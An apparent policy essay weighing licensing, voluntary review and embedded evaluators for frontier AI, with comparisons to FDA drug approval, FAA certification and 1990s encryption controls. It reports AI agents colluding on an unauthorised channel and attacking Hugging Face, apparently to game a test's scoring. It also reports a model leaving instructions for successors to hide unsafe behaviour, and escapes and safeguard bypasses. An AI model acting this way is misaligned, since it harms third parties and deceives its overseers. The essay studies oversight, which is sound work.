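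Customers can add tools too, without telling the developer. Sometimes the model stays the same but people learn more about it. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Amazon's researchers found a way round some of them within days of its release.

A review process can cover updates by requiring a new test whenever the developer makes a substantial change, but "substantial" is hard to define. If every new tool triggers a 30-day review, a product that changes each week will always be under review. The October browser would not be reviewed at all if only a new model counted as substantial.

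### The harm that came before release

The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an OpenAI test between 11 and 13 July 2026, when at least one of the models involved was still unreleased. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the test's scoring system worked.

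Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The company found out a week late, and an official waiting to review a finished model would have known nothing about it in that time.

According to IT Pro, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges in his lawsuit against OpenAI that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has ruled on that claim. But Anthropic and UK AISI also found that agents had acted without authorisation against real organisations during tests, so the problem extends beyond one company.

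Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does embedded evaluation itself, but the dates of the incident support its argument.

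Training also produces evidence that a reviewer of the finished model may never see. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A reviewer who saw such instructions during training could ask the developer for changes while they were still inexpensive to make, rather than asking it to abandon a finished product a month before launch.

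### Letting the state into the laboratory

The main objection to moving review earlier is that officials would be supervising research. A developer runs many experiments that never become products, and if each needed clearance, safety researchers would have to wait too. Officials would also see training methods that are more valuable to a rival than test scores.

Security agencies also have interests of their own. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president directed them in a June 2026 memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. An agency that inspected a laboratory could therefore also be a customer for the abilities it found, and might not want the developer to remove them.

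Government testers can also have accidents. AISI's July incident began with an internet connection it had deliberately left open. Testing more models earlier, often with their safeguards off, would give agents more chances to escape.

A government could avoid much of this by reviewing the conditions around the research and leaving the experiments to the company. It could require notice before a developer gives a large group of agents access to the internet, and check that someone is monitoring them and can shut them down. OpenAI could still have run its July test under such a rule, but only after showing that it could detect an escape.

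Reviewers can also work to a fixed schedule, regardless of release dates. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the non-profit METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. All four companies took part voluntarily. In a separate exercise, METR says, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Reviewers could do both without waiting for a finished product, and the second exercise tested the kind of protection that failed at OpenAI in July.

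### The agencies' resources

Earlier and more frequent reviews would need more staff, and the agencies are small. The most recent reliable public staffing figures are from 2024 and 2025, so some agencies may have grown since.

| Agency | Money | Staff and facilities |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | Part of NIST, and able to draw on its staff |
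| UK AISI | About £66 million a year in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff; priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million in contracts offered in 2025 for outside help with safety evaluations | More than 125 people in 2025, many of them working on law, policy or funding |

A budget of $10 million would pay for 20 specialists at $500,000 each, including equipment and overheads, and leave nothing for computing. Developers can reduce the computing bill by letting testers use company servers, as OpenAI did for METR. Classified tests are harder to share because they need cleared staff and secure facilities. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources American agencies will have for technical work such as building the classified benchmark.

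Governments already rely on outsiders for some of their tools. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions at least one government unit among the intended users of Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests. Sharing software saves money, but if several testers use the same tool, they may all miss the same problems.

Private funding is much larger. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice AISI's 2025 budget.

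### The first evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced that partnership on 18 September, making Accenture its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture doesn't meet.

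METR was the first to get the promised access. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations.

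Anthropic is creating three levels of access for evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest level. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, though some material may be redacted. Only METR has the highest level.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are narrower than METR's at Anthropic, as these three arrangements show:

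| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors have, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, data and models relevant to agreed questions | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, and selected safety tests |
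| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff approved by OpenAI | Researchers approved by OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results on internal-only models |

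Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI had fired him, but he knows what such work requires because he had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack.

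OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Evaluators can also ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the programme exists despite its limits, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model, but the public will read only about models already on the market. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can put pressure on the company, but an official deciding whether a new model is safe would have no right to see them.

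Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need to find the logs or get OpenAI's confirmation before reporting it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still tell readers about the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

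Even with generous access, there may be too few reviewers to check a whole lab. Anthropic applies Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors to METR, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of inspectors and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He seems right that they can't do a complete audit, but they may still find a serious fault if they can choose where to look. One METR employee found several in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks.

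Embedded evaluators can fill part of the gap left by a review at release because they are present while the company trains and uses its models, but they can't compel the company to act on a warning. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on actual decisions. METR told readers not to treat its test of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight. OpenAI did not make METR change any conclusions, but it had the legal right to block those that depended on confidential information.

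## What licensing would cost, and which models it would miss

A developer can ignore a warning from an embedded evaluator, but under licensing it couldn't release a model that officials had refused to license. Critics object that this power would delay useful products, favour the largest companies and do nothing about foreign models. Voluntary review has some of the same drawbacks, so each objection counts against licensing only to the extent that a compulsory licence makes the problem worse.

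### What a 30-day wait costs

A company's revenue roughly caps the sales it could lose while waiting for a review, as long as the new model wouldn't have immediately doubled its sales. Investors believed this autumn that OpenAI's annual revenue was about $70 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* reports that the actual figure in September was about $50 billion, and that the investors had applied a growth rate to the wrong starting point.

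Some of Anthropic's figures are firmer because the company had to publish its accounts before selling shares. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. By the end of July, sales were running at more than $65 billion a year. People familiar with its finances expected that rate to exceed $100 billion by the end of the year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches*.

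| Basis | 30 days of revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's actual revenue, first half of 2026 | $2.7 billion |
| OpenAI's annual rate in September | $4.1 billion |
| Anthropic's annual rate at the end of July | $5.3 billion |
| Anthropic's expected annual rate at the end of 2026 | $8.2 billion |

A developer would lose these sums only if it sold nothing for a month. In practice, customers keep paying for its older models while the new one is under review, and many of them will buy the new one a month later. The company can also use part of the month for safety tests it would have run anyway. Lost revenue also overstates lost profit, because answering customers' questions takes a lot of computing.

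A harsher assumption is that the wait delays all of a company's growth by a month. If Anthropic's annual revenue rate had stayed at $65 billion for an extra month after July and then followed its expected path, the company would have earned at most about $2.9 billion less by the end of December. That figure still overstates the cost of delaying one model, because Anthropic's growth also comes from new customers for its existing products.

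The Fable 5 shutdown is partial evidence of what a delay would cost a developer. The government kept Anthropic's best public model off the market for more than two weeks in June, yet the company's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to over $65 billion at the end of July, according to Gulf News. Revenue might have grown faster with Fable on sale, but the interruption clearly didn't cripple the company.

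A developer could lose more than a month's sales if large customers left for good. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If an average one of these five moved to a competitor, Anthropic would lose about 5% of its revenue, or over $3 billion a year at July's rate. The risk of losing customers can be greater under voluntary review than under licensing, because the developer's American competitors don't have to wait too.

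The greater danger in licensing is a wait with no fixed end. The draft order that Trump declined to sign in May set a maximum wait of 90 days, which would limit the cost to OpenAI to about $12 billion, but a law without a deadline would set no such limit. Customers need predictability as well. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks that build on a frontier model learned in June that the government could cut off their access without warning. That happened without a licensing law, which could at least have required notice.

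### What made drug approval work

People who want an approval system for AI often compare it with the one for medicines. The American system for medicines grew out of a disaster in 1937, when the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common antibacterial drug after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a toxic antifreeze chemical and killed more than 100 people, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models.

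Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If officials didn't object within 60 days, the company could sell it. Under that rule, thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, nearly reached the American market. The manufacturer applied in September 1960, and the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked the drug to birth defects in thousands of babies.

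*Certified Safe* reports 17 births in the United States of children with defects caused by thalidomide. Some American women had taken the drug because the manufacturer sent samples to more than 1,000 doctors before approval. An AI law that covered only public release would similarly miss models used inside the company or shared with selected partners.

In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required clinical trials to show that drugs worked. Reviews slowed, and in the late 1980s they often took more than two years. They sped up after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. The agency now aims to decide on most new active ingredients within ten months of an initial 60-day check, or within six months for urgent ones. So the wait depends partly on how many reviewers the government hires. But even six months would be a very long wait in AI,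 where OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about three months.

Drug approval works because the FDA can ask a narrow question about a fixed product. The company gives a tablet to thousands of patients and compares them with similar patients who didn't take it. Another team can repeat the trial, and the company later sells the same tablet it tested.

A model is easier to test than a tablet in some ways, because testers can make exact copies of it and run it thousands of times in a few days. But its abilities depend on what people attach to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argues that today's systems get their abilities from the model, the surrounding software and the computing power together. The advocacy group therefore wants the government to choose which developers to review instead of which models.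 De Mooy adds that important abilities increasingly come from several models working together. For example, testing one agent alone would have shown little about what 700 agents could do to Hugging Face.

Unlike with drugs, people also search for ways around an AI model's safeguards, and one discovery can suddenly invalidate a good test result. A disease may become resistant to a medicine, but no group of people is trying to make an approved painkiller poisonous.

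*Certified Safe* accepts much of this. It names five obstacles to its own proposal, including secret internal use, the difficulty of listing every requirement a safe model must meet, and the lack of reliable experiments to test each one. It urges governments and companies to improve their testing methods before an approval law takes effect. Without better tests, officials would have the FDA's power to refuse approval but not the evidence that makes the FDA's refusals credible. Voluntary reviewers have the same weak evidence, but their mistakes do less harm because they can't keep a harmless model off the market.

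### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

*Certified Safe* bases most of its plan on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A developer would need officials' authorisation before training a very large model. During training, the developer and officials would agree on a list of requirements, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and officials would check the results. A model that passed would get a document stating how the developer could use it and which precautions had to continue.

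The proposal praises the FAA for a record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count predates the January 2025 collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington, which killed 67 people. It also leaves out the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a plane the FAA had certified.

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so American law lets it appoint a manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's staff did much of this work for the 737 MAX. The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically when a sensor indicated it was climbing too steeply. A single faulty sensor could trigger the software. This happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the pilots couldn't regain control.

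During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful after an early safety assessment. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but that key certification engineers didn't. Those engineers approved the plane without understanding how dangerous MCAS was.

An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more than the FAA depended on Boeing, because few outsiders can test a frontier model and the companies own the computers that run it. OpenAI or Anthropic could also change a model after the main test, as Boeing changed MCAS. A licensing office would therefore need its own testers for the most dangerous abilities, and a rule that whoever judged the original version must also review any significant change.

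Congress kept the FAA's system of company inspectors after the 737 MAX crashes, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf and barred Boeing's managers from interfering with their work. An AI law could copy both rules for embedded evaluators. Passengers and foreign governments trusted the MAX partly because the FAA had certified it. Voluntary review also relies on company staff, but nobody is likely to mistake its results for an official guarantee.

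### Who can afford a licence

A licence costs a large company proportionally less than a small one. Suppose every applicant has to spend $20 million on staff, outside tests and legal advice. That is about three and a half hours of revenue for OpenAI, but six months of revenue for a start-up with yearly sales of $40 million. The start-up might sell itself to a larger company or never build the model, which would leave the large companies with fewer competitors.

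Governments can reduce this effect. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical application for a new drug, but it can waive the fee for a small company's first one. AI bills often exempt developers below a certain revenue. A licence would also add little to the existing barriers at the frontier. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic's contracts for computing and other infrastructure could total up to $807 billion. A start-up that can't afford a $20 million application couldn't compete at the frontier anyway. The cost would matter most to smaller companies that adapt someone else's model, if the law covered them.

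Even without licensing, large companies can also benefit if only they know the rules. On 9 September 2026, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the voluntary review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right.

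A large developer that has seen the framework can plan its training, tests and launch dates around it. A smaller one that hasn't must guess whether the government will want to see its model, and may struggle to reassure investors. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and its legal basis.

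The letter's argument is sound. A newcomer could find a published licensing law easier to deal with than a voluntary process whose rules only its competitors have read. But the letter doesn't name a company that has lost business because of the secrecy, and the framework's reported exemption for open-weight models spares many small developers.

### How programmers got round encryption controls

The American encryption controls that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court are also an example of one country restricting a technology that others can make. During much of the 1990s, companies could easily export software with 40-bit keys but needed special permission for most stronger products. A 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all.

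Netscape sold its web browser with strong encryption in the United States and weak encryption abroad. In August 1995 the French student Damien Doligez broke one message protected by the weak version in eight days, using computers at several French research institutions. Foreign customers had good reason to look for stronger products elsewhere, and a 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

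Americans also found ways round the rules. Supporters of the encryption program PGP exported its source code as printed books, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program. The American company RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary and hired local programmers, whose work didn't need an American licence. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

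Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, expects AI rules to become outdated even faster. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* quotes him predicting that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was finished. The 40-bit limit supports his concern only for fixed technical thresholds.

The comparison is weaker for training a model. A few good programmers can write an encryption program, but a frontier model needs a huge number of advanced chips, which are much easier to control. Once somebody publishes the weights, though, copying them is no harder than copying PGP. Despite the leaks under the encryption controls, millions of ordinary users abroad kept the weak version for years, which helped American intelligence agencies. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the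 old weak keys, which programmers had never removed.

### Models beyond the reach of a national licence

An American licensing law could stop an American company from releasing a model and a foreign company from selling one in the United States. Neither licensing nor voluntary review could stop a developer in Beijing from publishing weights on a server outside the United States, or recall the copies that people had downloaded.

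How much this matters depends on how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which varies with the test and the date.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, calculates that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from METR's task lengths, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On hacking, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Barry's newer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is six to seven months and uses a more recent Chinese model, GLM-5.3. The latest figures for general ability come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who counts back to the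 day a closed model first reached the same score.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Average of the leaders since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Fitted trend up to September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
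| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China), on 3 December | General ability | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo (United States), on 3 December | General ability | 177 days |

Open models appear to lag further behind on whole networks than on single hacking tasks, and a whole network is closer to a real attack. Raschka's figures also grow by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. All these figures compare publicly available models, so a developer with a stronger unreleased model has a longer lead than they show.

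Nobody knows whether the gap will keep shrinking. Mozilla calculated that the length of task open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates had continued from September, open models would have caught up in about 11 months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. But the gap may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months because of tighter American rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation.

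### Whether the gate is pointless

David Sacks's warning that approval rules would help China is convincing for American open-weight models. On Raschka's index, Amazon Ergo scores 323 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337. If officials had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo because of its general ability, anyone could have downloaded the higher-scoring Kimi instead. A sensible law would require officials to consider whether a model adds a danger beyond those of models already freely available.

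The argument is weaker for the most capable closed models, because no open model can yet match them. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Licensing could keep those closed models from criminals for some months. CAISI could also test GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission, so governments can at least learn what a foreign open model can do and warn the people it puts at risk.

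Having a model's weights isn't always enough to run it. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below the top. These hardware requirements should stop many amateurs from running the strongest models at home, but they won't stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal who rents the chips.

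### Whether it buys time for defenders

Early access under voluntary review already gives defenders much of the time to repair software that licensing would. Supporters of licensing can argue that even a few months are valuable for this work, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter lag between frontier and open-weight models leaves defenders less time to prepare.

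Suppose the government gets a new closed model on 1 January, its developer plans to release it on 1 February, and open models normally match a closed model six months after its release. Officials could allow the release or delay it until 1 May.

| | Release on schedule | Three-month refusal, rivals work independently | Three-month refusal, rivals learn from the released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders get access | 1 January | 1 January | 1 January |
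| Public release | 1 February | 1 May | 1 May |
| Comparable open-weight model | 1 August | 1 August | 1 November |
| Time before anyone can download such a model | 7 months | 7 months | 10 months |

Refusing release delays the open model only if its developers depend on the closed one, for instance by training on its answers. Chinese developers probably do to some extent, so the delay would be between zero and three months. Refusal also keeps criminals from using the hosted model until May, though this helps less the better its safeguards would have worked.

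Defenders also have to use the time. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's hospital trusts, because many computers still didn't have the patch. Thirty days would have been too short for those hospitals, but seven months might have been enough if someone had helped them install the patch.

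Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against July's attack, and its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. The 2017 WannaCry attack supports his point, since it disrupted hospitals that hadn't installed a patch released two months earlier. Most hospitals also lack skilled engineers like Hugging Face's, who could put a new model to work during an attack.

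### Sharing tests across borders

If more countries required approval, their delays could add up. If five governments each took 30 days to review a model, one after another, the developer would wait 150 days. Under mutual recognition, each government would accept the others' test results, and the developer could finish in 30 days. The United States and the EU already accept many of each other's inspections of drug factories.

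European regulators relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, so they repeated its mistake. After the crashes, they did their own review and cleared the plane two months later than the FAA. Governments could reduce the risk of repeating each other's mistakes on AI by sharing results and methods but making their own decisions, and by letting different institutes design different tests. Some of this would work under voluntary review too, since AISI and CAISI have already assessed Kimi K3 together. But a classified American threshold is difficult to share, and the White House has asked developers to keep new models from the British until American officials have finished with them.

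An agreement with China would matter more, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump ruled out slowing American development and said he didn't want to share much because the United States led "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half". Judging by the public models, the lead appears much shorter.

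An incident channel could help the two governments tell an escaped agent from a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't keep a dangerous model off the internet. To do that, both governments would have to make their developers test models for hacking and biological dangers before publishing the weights. Each government could check the other's compliance without sending inspectors into its laboratories, by downloading the published models and running the tests itself. By then, however, a model that failed could not be recalled.
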